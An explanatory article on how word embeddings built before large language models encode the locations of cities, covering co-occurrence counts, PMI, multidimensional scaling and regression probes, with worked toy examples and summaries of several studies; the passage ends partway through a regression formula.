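# Geographic information in word embeddings before large language models

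## How can word counts contain information about places?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that a program assigns to a word after processing a large body of text. The kinds of embeddings that preceded large language models are based only on which words appear near each other. The programs that produce them are given no maps or coordinates, yet a researcher can use the embeddings of a few hundred city names to work out roughly where the cities are.

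Word counts can contain geographic information because people use overlapping vocabulary to write about neighbouring places. The vocabulary overlaps because such places tend to share a language, a climate and a government, and because the same articles often mention them together. It is less obvious how much geographic information the counts contain and how to extract it.

This question is now debated because of a claim about transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, decoded latitude and longitude from transformers' internal states and took the result as evidence that the models had learned something like a map. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried the same decoding on plain word embeddings to find out how much of it requires a transformer.

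### Counting which words appear together

Two words co-occur when they appear near each other, or in the same paragraph or document. "Co-occurrence" can also mean the number of times they do. Researchers choose how near the words must be. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg used a window of two words on either side. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) used a window of sixteen words on either side and gave closer pairs more weight, so that one adjacent pair counts as much as sixteen pairs at the edge of the window.

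Suppose a small collection of travel writing mentions four cities, and someone counts how often five other words appear near each name. Lisbon and Porto are less than 300 km apart. Osaka and Nairobi are thousands of kilometres from both and from each other. These counts are invented:

| | Portuguese | Atlantic | yen | Kenyan | airport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Porto | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
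| Osaka | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| Nairobi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 6 |

Each row is already a vector. Lisbon is (10, 4, 0, 0, 6), which one can picture as an arrow in a space with five axes, one per context word. Two cities that keep similar company have arrows pointing in similar directions, and the usual measure of this is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the arrows. To compute it, multiply the matching entries of two rows and add up the products (this sum is the dot product), then divide by the lengths of the two arrows. For Lisbon and Porto:

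dot product = 10×8 + 4×6 + 6×6 = 140

lengths = √152 ≈ 12.3 and √136 ≈ 11.7

cosine = 140 / (12.3 × 11.7) ≈ 0.97

Because counts are never negative, the cosine ranges from 0 (no neighboring words in common) to 1 (the same neighboring words in the same proportions). Dividing by the lengths removes the effect of word frequency. If every number in Lisbon's row doubled because the collection mentioned Lisbon twice as often, its cosine with Porto would still be 0.97.

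The similarity between Lisbon and Osaka is 0.19, all of it from the word "airport", which is unrelated to either city's location.

### Pointwise mutual information

The trouble with "airport" is general. Some words appear near everything, and raw counts give them influence that they have not earned. The standard correction is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words co-occur than they would by chance:

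PMI(w, c) = log ( P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) )

Here P(w, c) is the share of all counted pairs that consist of word w and context word c, P(w) is the share that contain w, and P(c) is the share that contain c. If the two words occurred independently, the ratio would be 1 and its logarithm 0. In terms of counts, Levy and Goldberg multiply the pair's count by the total number of pairs, divide by the product of the two words' totals, and take the logarithm.

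The invented table has 80 pairs. Lisbon appears in 20 of them and "airport" in 24, so the number of pairs of Lisbon with "airport" expected by chance is 20 × 24 / 80 = 6, which matches the table. The PMI is therefore log(6 / 6) = 0, and "airport" contributes nothing. For "Portuguese", the expected number is 20 × 18 / 80 = 4.5 and the actual number is 10, so the PMI is log(10 / 4.5) ≈ 0.80 in natural logarithms.

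Word pairs that never occur together are a problem because their PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. A common fix is to set every negative value to zero, which gives positive PMI. Levy and Goldberg offer an intuition for why this does little harm: people easily associate Canada with snow, but would struggle to come up with "desert" as a word that doesn't go with Canada. Under positive PMI, the cosine between Lisbon and Osaka falls to 0, while the cosine between Lisbon and Porto stays at 0.90.

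The toy table therefore separates nearby places from distant ones, but it doesn't show degrees of distance. Lisbon is exactly as different from Nairobi as it is from Osaka, although Nairobi is much closer. Graded similarities need many more columns, including words that some distant places share and others do not. Real tables have these columns. The one that Levy and Goldberg built from English Wikipedia had 189,533 words as rows and the same number as columns. The columns include city names, so the table also records how often two cities appear in the same stretch of text.

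### Four ways of making word vectors

Rows with 189,533 entries are unwieldy, and most of the entries are zero. The four methods relevant here all produce a much shorter vector for each word.

Latent semantic analysis (LSA) is the oldest of these methods. Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990), in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, devised it to help people find documents that match a query in meaning but not in wording. Its table has a row for each word and a column for each document or passage, so two words can co-occur even when they are paragraphs apart. Landauer, Laham and Foltz, in *Learning Human-like Knowledge by Singular Value Decomposition*, describe the procedure in four steps. The first is to count how often each word appears in each passage. The second is to take logarithms of the counts and scale down the words that are spread evenly over many passages. The third is to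 apply singular value decomposition, a technique from linear algebra that rewrites a table as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much of the table each accounts for. The fourth is to keep the largest patterns, typically around 300 for the best results, and discard the rest. A word's vector is its set of weights in the remaining patterns.

Word2vec learns word vectors without building a table of co-occurrence counts. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) proposed two designs for learning vectors from very large texts. Later that year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) refined one of them, skip-gram. Skip-gram starts with random vectors, moves through the text, and adjusts each word's vector so that it better predicts the words nearby.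 In the version with "negative sampling", the program compares each pair of nearby words from the text, such as "France" and "Paris", with a handful of pairs whose second word is drawn at random from the vocabulary. It slightly raises the dot product for the real pair and lowers it for the random ones. It also skips many occurrences of very common words, because seeing "France" near "the" is of little use.

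GloVe, which Pennington, Socher and Manning published in 2014, goes back to explicit counts. The program counts co-occurrences over the whole body of text, then adjusts the vectors until the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a separate constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of their co-occurrence count. The constants account for how common each word is on its own, so the dot product approximates PMI.

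FastText extends skip-gram to use the spelling of words. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, represent a word as the sum of a vector for the whole word and vectors for the fragments of three to six letters inside it. This gives usable vectors to rare words, and even to words that never appeared in the training text. As a side effect, the vectors for Volgograd and Leningrad have a component in common because both names contain "grad", even if the two names appear near different words.

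These procedures have a common core, though they look quite different. Levy and Goldberg showed this for word2vec with negative sampling, and the invented table illustrates their argument. Lisbon and "Portuguese" form 10 genuine pairs. If the program draws one random partner for each genuine one, Lisbon gets 20 random partners, of which 4.5 on average will be "Portuguese". Training therefore pushes the dot product of the two vectors up 10 times and down an average of 4.5 times. Each push weakens as the dot product moves in its direction, and the pushes balance when the dot product equals log(10 / 4.5), which is the PMI. With k random partners for each genuine one, the balance point is PMI minus log k, the same shift for every pair of words.

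The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough for each dot product to take its value independently of the others. With 300 numbers per word they are far too short, so training reaches a compromise that favours frequent pairs. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, therefore treat word2vec and GloVe vectors as approximations to a PMI-like table that keep only its strongest patterns. Karkada and colleagues do the same, and use this to explain why coordinates are easy to read off the vectors. LSA matches this description less closely because its columns are passages and its weighting is not PMI, though the weighting serves a similar purpose. All four methods can still be described as approximate compressions of a PMI-like table.

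Compression also helps capture similarities between places. It keeps only a few hundred patterns, so columns that rise and fall together have to share one. Two small towns may therefore end up with similar vectors even if they have no context words in common, provided the words around one town tend to appear with the words around the other.

### Getting a map out

Researchers have used two routes from vectors to positions, and they ask for different amounts of help.

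Multidimensional scaling (MDS) takes a table of similarities between places, such as all the pairwise cosines, and arranges the places as points on a plane so that similar places lie close together and dissimilar ones far apart. It does not need the places' coordinates. A typical program starts from a rough arrangement, compares the distances on the plane with those implied by the table, and keeps moving the points until it can't reduce the mismatch any further. Given the raw cosines from the invented table, it would put Lisbon and Porto almost on top of each other and Osaka and Nairobi at the other two corners of a nearly equilateral triangle. The arrangement has no fixed orientation or scale, so anyone comparing it with an atlas must first rotate and rescale it, and perhaps flip it.

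A probe does need coordinates. It is a simple model, usually a linear regression, that someone trains to predict a property such as latitude from a vector. For a vector with 300 entries the formula is

predicted latitude = b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₃₀₀v₃₀₀

where v₁ to v₃₀₀ are the entries for a given city and the constant b and the weights a₁ to a₃₀₀ are the same for all cities. A second formula of the same form predicts longitude. The researcher supplies vectors and true coordinates for some of the places, and the computer finds the weights that bring the predictions closest. Most studies use ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights.

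MDS arranges cities by the overall similarity of their contexts, so it shows geography only if geography accounts for much of that similarity. If fame or size mattered more, it would arrange the cities by fame or size. A probe can detect even a weak geographic component in the vectors. It will therefore usually recover more geographic information than MDS, but some of that information may come from the coordinates in its training examples.

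Probes need to be tested on places that were not used to fit them, because a regression with more weights than examples and no penalty can generally match its training cities perfectly, even if the vectors are random numbers. In *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017) fitted their regression on 124 cities, and most of the vectors they examined had 300 entries. They kept back 316 other places for testing.

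How the researcher chooses the test places also matters. If the choice is random, a probe tested on Porto has very likely been trained on Lisbon. A harder test holds out a whole country or continent, so that the probe has to extrapolate to a region absent from its training data.

The usual score is R², the share of a quantity's variance that a prediction explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean)

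Suppose three held-out cities are at latitudes 50, 30 and 10. Their mean is 30, and the squared differences from it add up to 800. If a probe predicts 40, 30 and 20, its squared errors add up to 200 and R² is 0.75. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the mean every time scores 0. A probe that does worse than this has a negative score, so predicting 10, 30 and 50, the right latitudes in reverse, gives −3. The probe that scores 0.75 places two of the three cities ten degrees off, or about 1,100 km, so a probe with a respectable R² on a worldwide set of places can still make errors the size of a large country.

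### Static vectors and activations

LSA, word2vec, GloVe and fastText produce static word vectors, meaning that each word has one list of numbers that stays the same in every sentence. "Georgia" therefore has a single vector, which blends the American state with the country in the Caucasus. When a name has several words, Barenholtz averages their vectors, so "New York" becomes the midpoint between "New" and "York" unless the vocabulary includes the phrase as a unit.

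A transformer instead splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, called an activation, for every token. The activation depends on the surrounding text or, in models like Llama-2, only on the preceding text. By the later layers, the activation for "York" can differ depending on whether "New" came before it. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each place name through the model, recorded the activation at the name's last token, and fitted a ridge regression to the activations at each layer.

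The same probe works for both kinds of vector, since a regression needs only a list of numbers and a target. Gurnee and Tegmark note that a successful probe shows the information is linearly available in the activations, but does not imply that the model uses it. The two kinds of vector are also not quite as distinct as the definitions suggest, because a transformer starts with one fixed vector per token and adds context only in its layers.

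## What did early studies recover without being given any coordinates?

The idea that places mentioned together lie near each other is older than word vectors. Tobler and Wineburg (1971), in *A Cappadocian Speculation*, used it to look for lost towns named on clay tablets, which Assyrian merchants wrote almost 4,000 years ago in Cappadocia, in what is now central Turkey. The tablets name 119 towns, and the locations of some are no longer known. Tobler and Wineburg treated "the mere mention of two town names on the same tablet" as a link between the towns, as quoted in a review of such work, *Using toponym co-occurrences to measure relationships between places* (2018). They also assumed that "near things are more related than distant things", a maxim of Tobler's now called the first law of geography.

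To get from links to distances, they used a formula modelled on Newton's law of gravity:

I = k × P₁ × P₂ / D²

Here I is the number of tablets that name both towns, P₁ and P₂ are the sizes of the towns, D is the distance between them and k is a constant. If two pairs of towns have the same sizes but one pair is twice as far apart, the more distant pair should appear together on a quarter as many tablets. Solving for distance gives D² = k × P₁ × P₂ / I. If we measure a town's size by how often it appears in the records, the right-hand side is proportional to the inverse of the ratio inside the PMI formula, so a high PMI means a short distance.

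Barjamovic, Chaney and colleagues (2019), in *Trade, Merchants, and the Lost Cities of the Bronze Age*, tried a similar calculation on a much larger set of tablets, covering 15 Anatolian cities with known positions and 10 lost ones. Of the 2,806 tablets that name at least two cities, they used only the 198 that describe a shipment or a journey between them. With the known cities held in place, the gravity formula put the lost ones an average of 154 km from the sites that Barjamovic, a historian, had earlier proposed on other grounds. A fuller economic model of the trade reduced that distance to 87 km. These distances aren't strictly errors, because the proposed sites are themselves educated guesses. The formula also puts two cities that never appear together infinitely far apart, which is a problem because most pairs of these 25 cities have no recorded trade.

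Modern text is less sparse. *Using toponym co-occurrences* counted joint mentions of 1,639 Dutch towns and villages in billions of web pages and found that a gravity model fits the counts very well. Exceptions included newer suburbs near a big city, which had weak links to other places, and some small towns that had once been important, which kept stronger links than their present size would predict.

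### Fifty American cities in three newspapers

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) asked whether ordinary prose contains the layout of a country even when it wasn't written to describe it. They took the 50 largest cities in the United States (with three slightly smaller ones included by mistake) and random samples of the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* from 1994 to 1996. Each sample had between 3 and 5 million words, which is tiny by later standards. Memphis and Nashville might never appear in the same paragraph in so little text, so Louwerse and Zwaan used latent semantic analysis (LSA), which can detect similarity between words that never occur together.

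For each newspaper, they dropped paragraphs with fewer than 100 words, built a word-by-paragraph table and compressed it to 300 dimensions. They then computed the cosine between every pair of the 50 cities and used multidimensional scaling (MDS) to arrange the cities on a plane to match those cosines. They used the cities' true longitudes and latitudes only afterwards, to compare them with the coordinates on the plane.

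In all three newspapers, the first axis of the plane correlated with longitude and the second with latitude. To score both axes at once, the study used bidimensional regression, which Tobler had helped to develop. This method shifts, turns and resizes the recovered map as a whole until it fits the real one as closely as possible, then gives a single correlation for how well the points match. The last column below gives the correlation between a city's population and how often the newspaper mentions it. The last row is for human participants.

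| | Longitude | Latitude | Both together | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.607 | 0.322 | 0.529 | 0.847 |
| *New York Times* | 0.286 | 0.403 | 0.277 | 0.839 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.324 | 0.437 | 0.427 | 0.612 |
| Students | 0.806 | 0.829 | 0.562 | 0.507 |

The newspaper maps match the cities' true positions only weakly. The *Wall Street Journal* map's correlation of 0.529 means that the recovered positions account for 28% of the variation in the true ones. Using this map to guess where the cities are would reduce the typical error by about 15%, compared with putting all 50 cities at their average position. The *New York Times* map would reduce it by 4%.

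The recovered maps beat chance, though the *New York Times* map only just does. A later study, *The Chinese Route Argument* (Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai, 2012), ran a thousand simulations that randomly paired recovered and true positions for about the same number of cities. The average bidimensional correlation was 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.06 or 0.07 depending on the set of cities. The *New York Times* map's score of 0.277 is about two standard deviations above that average.

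Some information is lost before the map is compared with real geography. Distances on the plane account for only 51% to 62% of the variation in the distances the program was meant to reproduce. The other similarities and differences among these cities don't fit on any flat map.

The students in the last row were 28 undergraduates living in or around Memphis. They marked the 50 cities on a sheet that showed a square for the United States and two axes, with no borders or coastline. Their averaged positions correlated above 0.8 with both longitude and latitude, far higher than most of the newspapers' correlations. Yet their bidimensional score was only 0.562, and Louwerse and Zwaan found no significant difference between that and the newspapers' scores. The square may partly explain the low score, because the country is much wider than it is tall and bidimensional regression has to resize both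 directions by the same factor. The separate correlations for longitude and latitude therefore look like the fairer comparison.

Louwerse and Zwaan also claim that the longitude estimates from the newspapers were more accurate than the students', with an average error of 22 against 33 on a scale from 0 to 100. This claim deserves little weight. On latitude, the same measure gives the newspapers an error of 45 and the students 31. If the scale runs from the southernmost city to the northernmost, guessing the midpoint every time would give an error of about 16, so something is wrong with the measure or with how the maps were lined up for it. Louwerse and Zwaan also use this measure to argue that each newspaper's map is least accurate in the newspaper's own part of the country, so that finding is shaky too.

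### Why the maps are so noisy

The newspaper text reflected cities' populations much more clearly than their positions. Much of the fit for population depends on New York, though, which is by far the largest city and, in two of the three newspapers, by far the most mentioned. For other cities, the number of mentions follows news value. The *New York Times* sample mentions Boston 1,679 times, Houston 353 times and Virginia Beach twice, though Houston had nearly three times as many people as Boston.

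Two mentions are hardly enough to locate a city, and rarely mentioned cities did tend to be located less accurately. In the *New York Times*, the bidimensional correlation was 0.239 for the 33 least-mentioned cities and 0.587 for the seven most-mentioned. This suggests that more mentions help, but a high correlation can easily occur by chance with only seven cities.

City names also add noise to the similarity scores. The cosine between "New York" and "New Orleans" was 0.88, but "New York" also had a cosine of 0.54 with "new book", so some of its similarity to other cities comes from the word "new" rather than from geography. "Washington" is a state as well as a city. The "Arlington" on the list was the one in Texas, but an east coast reporter could easily have meant the one in Virginia. Given these problems, Louwerse and Zwaan thought it remarkable to find any correlation at all, which seems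 fair.

They also tested whether one of the 300 LSA dimensions already tracked longitude or latitude, which would have made the MDS step unnecessary. The best single dimension for longitude had a correlation of between 0.41 and 0.49, depending on the newspaper, and the best for latitude between 0.27 and 0.37. But searching 300 dimensions for a match with 50 cities should produce a best correlation of about 0.4 by chance, and the best dimension was a different one in each newspaper. If the vectors contain geographic information, it is spread over many dimensions. MDS picks up some of it through the overall similarities.

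### Could it just be the datelines?

Newspaper stories often open with a dateline, the name of a city followed by its state. If the datelines of stories from Memphis and Nashville both include "Tennessee" or an abbreviation of it, LSA will give the two cities similar vectors whatever the stories are about. Louwerse and Zwaan worried about this. The correlations would still be real, but they would be much less interesting because they would reflect a newspaper convention rather than the way people write about places.

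Louwerse and Zwaan ran a second test without newspapers or LSA. The test used Google's published counts of short word sequences from about a trillion words of web text, some 250,000 times as much as a newspaper sample. They counted how often two of the 50 city names appeared within the same sequence of four or five words, and gave the raw counts to the MDS program. The recovered axes correlated at 0.36 with longitude and 0.32 with latitude, and the bidimensional correlation was 0.32. This result is in the same range as those from the two weaker newspapers.

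The test rules out the simplest version of the worry. It counts only how often two city names appear together, so a shared state name cannot link cities that are never mentioned together, and most of the web is not in newspaper format. Direct joint mentions of cities therefore contain some geographic signal.

The newspaper correlations could still come largely from state names, since nobody removed the datelines and ran LSA again. The web counts also include fixed phrases. "Dallas–Fort Worth" fits within five words, and the list of 50 cities contains several such clusters, including San Francisco with Oakland and San Jose, and Los Angeles with Long Beach. A few neighbouring cities that people often name together could produce part of the correlation, even if the counts did not reflect finer differences in distance. Louwerse and Zwaan also used raw counts, which favour big cities because they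 are not divided by how often each name occurs, as they are in PMI.

They called the fit "poor", as the plane accounted for just 23% of the variation in the distances it was supposed to reproduce. Direct counts did no better than LSA on a few million words, despite using more text, so LSA evidently benefited from indirect similarity.

### Chinese, Arabic and Middle-earth

*The Chinese Route Argument* repeated the LSA and MDS procedure in two other languages. The title plays on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about someone who manipulates Chinese symbols without understanding them. Louwerse and colleagues wanted to know how much geography such a person could work out from the symbols alone.

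The Chinese test used 165 books, mostly history, philosophy, economics and fiction, and the country's 50 largest cities, minus two for which the cosine calculation failed. The correlations were 0.64 for latitude, 0.33 for longitude and 0.57 for both together. The Middle Eastern test used Arabic books and news, over 90% of it history and fiction, and another 50 cities. Its correlations were 0.41 for latitude, 0.57 for longitude and 0.53 for both. These correlations are at least as high as the best from the American newspapers, and datelines can't have contributed much to them. How often a city was mentioned again correlated with its population, at 0.47 in Chinese and 0.61 in Arabic.

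The paper prints the recovered position of every city, which makes it possible to see what maps with such scores look like. The Chinese one gets a region right. The seven cities of the far northeast, from Anshan up to Harbin, all lie towards one end of the first axis, between 1.28 and 1.98 on a scale that starts at −1.30. Only one other city, Shijiazhuang, falls among them. At close range the map is often hopeless. Suzhou and Wuxi are about 40 km apart, and the map puts them near opposite ends of the second axis. (Suzhou also appears twice in the table, the second time with coordinates that match Xuzhou, more than 400 km away, so one of the 48 points is probably a mistake.)

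According to the paper's text, the cities on the Middle Eastern map come from nine Arabic-speaking countries, including Egypt and Yemen but not Saudi Arabia. But the table lists cities in Iran, Iraq, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Jordan, Lebanon and Afghanistan. All 19 Iranian cities have positive values on the second axis, and the 31 others have negative ones. On the first axis, every Iraqi city is positive and every Saudi and Syrian city is negative. Distance hardly seems to matter among the Saudi and Syrian cities. Homs, in western Syria, appears almost on top of Dammam, which is about 1,500 km away on the Persian Gulf.

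A map like this can still have a correlation of 0.57 with longitude, because Iran lies east of the other countries. The map seems to group cities by country more than it shows where they are. The summary correlations are not enough to tell these two apart. The same doubt applies to the American results, because the four corners of the country differ in many ways besides position.

Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, extended the method to a fictional world, using the text of *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*. Co-occurrences of city names in the text predicted the cities' longitude and latitude on the map of Middle-earth. They also asked people who had read the books and people who had memorised a map to place the cities. The two groups gave very similar answers, but the estimates computed from the text were closer to the readers'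 answers than to the map group's.

The reasons why neighbouring places share vocabulary in the real world, such as trade and news coverage, don't apply to Middle-earth. Any geographic signal in the books must come from how Tolkien arranged the story. It most likely comes from the plot, because characters travel on foot or on horseback and reach neighbouring places one after another, so the names appear in neighbouring passages.

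Tolkien worked with maps and took care to make the journeys fit them, so the geography did not come from language alone. A consistent layout existed before the word counts did. Text can pass on a layout that exists only on paper and in a writer's head, so recovering a map from word counts is not evidence that the text was based on a real place.

### Telling north from south

In all the MDS studies, even a perfect table of similarities would not have let the program tell north from south or east from west, because turning a map upside down or mirroring it doesn't change the distances between places. Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge this limitation.

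In practice the researcher settles the matter by looking at an atlas, and names the axes the same way. The first axis matched longitude for the American newspapers but latitude for both China and the Middle East, and a researcher could not tell this from the word counts alone. So these studies did use a little coordinate information at the very end.

A reader would need to know the locations of three cities to work out where the rest are on a map recovered from text. One known city fixes the map's position but leaves it free to rotate, change size and flip. A second fixes its direction and scale, and a third, off the line through the first two, rules out the mirror image. Louwerse and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they suggest that a reader could locate the other Chinese cities knowing only where Ürümqi is and that the other words are city names. Still, three cities is very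 little help compared with the hundred or more that a regression typically learns from.

Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, found a way to do without the atlas. The words "north", "south", "east" and "west" have vectors of their own, and a city's similarity to them can supply the missing orientation. For each city they computed two numbers:

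linguistic latitude = cos(city, North) − cos(city, South)

linguistic longitude = cos(city, East) − cos(city, West)

If a city's vector has a cosine of 0.30 with "North" and 0.22 with "South" (invented figures), its linguistic latitude is the difference, 0.08. A city with a lower value should lie farther south. Subtracting helps correct for the fact that some cities are close to all four direction words simply because they appear in more geographical writing. The procedure uses no training or multidimensional scaling, and it places each city without reference to any other.

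Gatti and colleagues tested this method on 25 European capitals, using ready-made fastText vectors in eight languages. True latitude accounted for 24% of the variation in linguistic latitude, and true longitude for 10% of the variation in linguistic longitude. Both relationships were statistically significant and in the right direction, so the vectors contain some information about north-south and east-west position. But a capital ten degrees farther north scored only about 0.02 higher on linguistic latitude, and many capitals came out in the wrong order. Linguistic latitude also helped predict how quickly Italian students picked the more northerly of two Italian cities.

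It is unclear why longitude does so much worse. One plausible reason is that "East" and "West" have had a political meaning in Europe for most of a century. Vienna lies east of Prague, but much Cold War writing put Vienna in the West and Prague in the East.

The method also works to some extent on a much smaller scale. Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2023), in *A Map of Words*, applied it to the names of underground stations in Berlin, London, Madrid, Milan and Paris. They first compared distances between fastText vectors with distances on the ground and found a positive relationship in every city except Madrid, where it was not significant. They then computed linguistic latitudes and longitudes from the direction words, and these predicted the true coordinates. For London, they also compared the vector distances with the schematic Tube map, which distorts distances to keep the lines tidy.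 The vector distances matched the schematic map as well as they matched the real layout, so they were evidently too coarse to distinguish the two.

Accuracy was lower than for whole countries. Anceresi and colleagues attributed this to station names that have other meanings, names made of several words, and thin coverage of some stations in the training text. Direction words in the names also complicate this method, since a station called "East" something may end up close to the vector for "East" wherever it is. In London, that would help with East Ham, which is in the east of the city, but not with West Ham, which is also in the east, or East Acton, which is in the west.

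## How accurately can a trained regression read positions and distances from word vectors?

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) and the direction-word method both rely on cosines between word vectors, and every entry of a vector affects the cosine, whether or not it carries geographic information. A regression trained on known coordinates can give little weight to the parts of the vector that don't help predict location.

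Suppose each city's vector had just two numbers, one for fame that runs from 0 to 100 and one for latitude that runs from 0 at the equator to 1 at 60° north. Distances between these vectors would depend almost entirely on fame, so MDS would line the cities up from obscure to famous. A regression trained on a few dozen cities would give fame a weight of 0 and the latitude number a weight of 60, and would predict every latitude correctly. With real vectors, the weights define a direction in the 300-dimensional space, and a city's predicted latitude depends on how far its vector extends along that direction.

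The accuracy figures below are all for places whose coordinates the computer did not have.

### Locating a city from known neighbours

*Grounding the Ungrounded* (Recchia and Louwerse, 2014) showed how the known coordinates of some places can help locate another, even before anyone fits weights. In its example, a reader comes across Hayward in a passage that also mentions San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley. If the reader knows where those three are, they can reasonably guess that Hayward is in the Bay Area.

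Recchia and Louwerse first reran Louwerse and Zwaan's newspaper study with more text and a range of settings, still without using coordinates to recover positions. The best settings gave an average correlation of 0.66 between recovered and true positions, compared with 0.28 to 0.53 in the original study. Part of this gain may come from the scoring. They used a version of bidimensional regression that can stretch the recovered map by different amounts in different directions, which can raise the correlation but not lower it. They also chose the best settings by looking at the scores.

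Recchia and Louwerse then treated one of the 50 American cities as unknown in each run and gave the program the real coordinates of the other 49. The program kept those 49 fixed and moved only the unknown city until its distances to the rest matched the similarities from latent semantic analysis (LSA) as closely as possible. With the best settings the correlation was 0.68, hardly better than before. The known cities helped much more when the settings were bad. As Recchia and Louwerse varied the minimum length of the newspaper documents, the correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 without coordinates but never fell below 0.63 with them. The best result probably improved so little because the program still relied on cosines between whole vectors, so fame and other irrelevant similarities still distorted the estimates.

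Another of their methods replaced LSA with the Google counts of four- and five-word sequences that had given Louwerse and Zwaan a correlation of only 0.32. Recchia and Louwerse listed 1,283 American places with at least 20,000 inhabitants, leaving out names that two such places share and names that are also words in the Scrabble dictionary. For each of the 50 cities, they computed its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with every place on the list and kept the places with the highest values. They then found the city closest to that group, removed any place more than 600 miles from that city, and averaged the latitudes and longitudes of the rest.

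Recchia and Louwerse's estimates had a correlation with true positions of between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on how many neighbours they kept. Keeping ten gave the smallest average error in distance. Two things presumably helped. PMI corrects for how often each name occurs, and the known places were densely spaced, so a big city was likely to share a five-word snippet with its own suburbs, whose average position is close to the city's. Recchia and Louwerse describe the result as an existence proof, not as evidence that PMI beats LSA. It required roughly a terabyte of text and more than a thousand known locations.

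### Predicting coordinates from news vectors

Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, trained a regression directly on word vectors. They used existing word2vec vectors with 1,000 entries, built from 100 billion words of news, and took facts about 260 countries and 1,645 cities from Freebase, a public database. They fitted the regression on 60% of the places, used another 20% to choose its settings and tested it on the remaining 20% (about 52 countries and 329 cities). For each test country, the regression predicted attributes ranging from latitude to fertility rate without having been trained on any data about that country.

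They rescaled each numeric attribute to run from 0 to 1 and used logistic regression, which keeps predictions inside that range:

predicted value = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₁₀₀₀v₁₀₀₀

The prediction always rises with s, so the order of the countries on each attribute still depends on a single direction in the vector space.

Gupta and colleagues scored each test country's predicted value by placing it in the list of all countries' true values and counting how many places it was from the correct position. They took the median over the test countries and divided it by the length of the list, which gives a normalized rank score where 0 is perfect. Latitude and longitude together scored 0.07, the best of more than 30 groups of numeric attributes, compared with 0.30 for always guessing the average. Freebase had positions for about 250 countries, so the median error was about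 18 places, compared with about 75 for guessing the average.

The regression predicted international calling codes better than the constant guess did, scoring 0.12 against 0.27. These codes follow geography. Those beginning with 2 are mostly African, and those beginning with 4 belong to western and northern Europe. The numeric country codes of the International Organization for Standardization run in roughly alphabetical order, and the regression did slightly worse on them than the constant guess, at 0.26 against 0.23. Fitting 1,000 weights is therefore not enough to produce good predictions for held-out countries, because the attribute also has to correspond to something in the way people write about the country.

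Gupta and colleagues also compared distances between cities. The cosine between two cities' raw word2vec vectors had a correlation of −0.45 with the distance between them, negative because similar cities tend to be close. Distances computed from the predicted coordinates had a correlation of 0.88 with the actual distances, raising the explained variance from 20% to 77%. Both measures used the same vectors, so most of the information about distance was already in them, but the plain cosine obscured it by mixing in other kinds of similarity.

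For countries the improvement was much smaller, from 0.36 to 0.49 in size. The regression had only 156 countries to learn from, compared with 987 cities. It also usually had other cities from the same country as a test city among its training examples, a kind of help it lacked for countries. The 0.88 for cities also slightly overstates the regression's accuracy. Most pairs of cities in a worldwide list are thousands of kilometres apart, so a formula that puts each city in roughly the right part of the world will get most distances nearly right. If it places Madrid 500 km too far east, the distance to Tokyo barely changes, but the distance to Lisbon doubles.

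### Islands in the wrong ocean

Some of the errors match cultural associations. The regression placed Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, where Mauritius and the Seychelles are, instead of the Pacific. Gupta and colleagues suggest that Mauritius and the Seychelles, which are better known, are the prototype of the beautiful island and draw the predicted positions of the other islands towards them. The regression also moved Panama, El Salvador and Nicaragua towards South America, which Gupta and colleagues call their "cultural center of gravity".

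The raw vectors have more of this bias than the predicted coordinates. Cosines between the raw vectors place German and Spanish cities much too far from each other, and cities within either country slightly too close together. This distortion disappears in the predicted coordinates. Cities in Mexico and Spain come out too close by either method, but by much less after the regression. One would expect this if the fitted weights favour directions that track position over directions that track language.

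The island error may also arise because longitude jumps from +180 to −180 in the middle of the Pacific. Tuvalu and Tonga are neighbours, but a database lists their longitudes as about +179 and −175. The average of the two is 2, which is roughly the longitude of Paris. If the vectors indicate that a country is a Pacific island but not which side of the 180° meridian it is on, the safest prediction is an average of the two groups. More of the island states have positive longitudes, so that average is not far from the longitude of Mauritius.

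### Putting the cities on a globe

The regression that Konkol and colleagues used avoids the problem, because it predicts a point in three-dimensional space. They treat the Earth as a perfect sphere and give each city three coordinates:

x = cos(latitude) × cos(longitude)

y = cos(latitude) × sin(longitude)

z = sin(latitude)

Every city is then a point on a sphere of radius 1. The North Pole is (0, 0, 1), and the place where the equator meets the Greenwich meridian is (1, 0, 0). Tuvalu and Tonga, which are near each other, have nearly the same coordinates.

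Let X be a table with one row per training city, containing the city's word vector, and Y a table with the same rows, containing the three true coordinates. The regression looks for a table of weights T such that XT, the predicted positions, comes close to Y. It does this by minimising

‖XT − Y‖² + α‖T‖²

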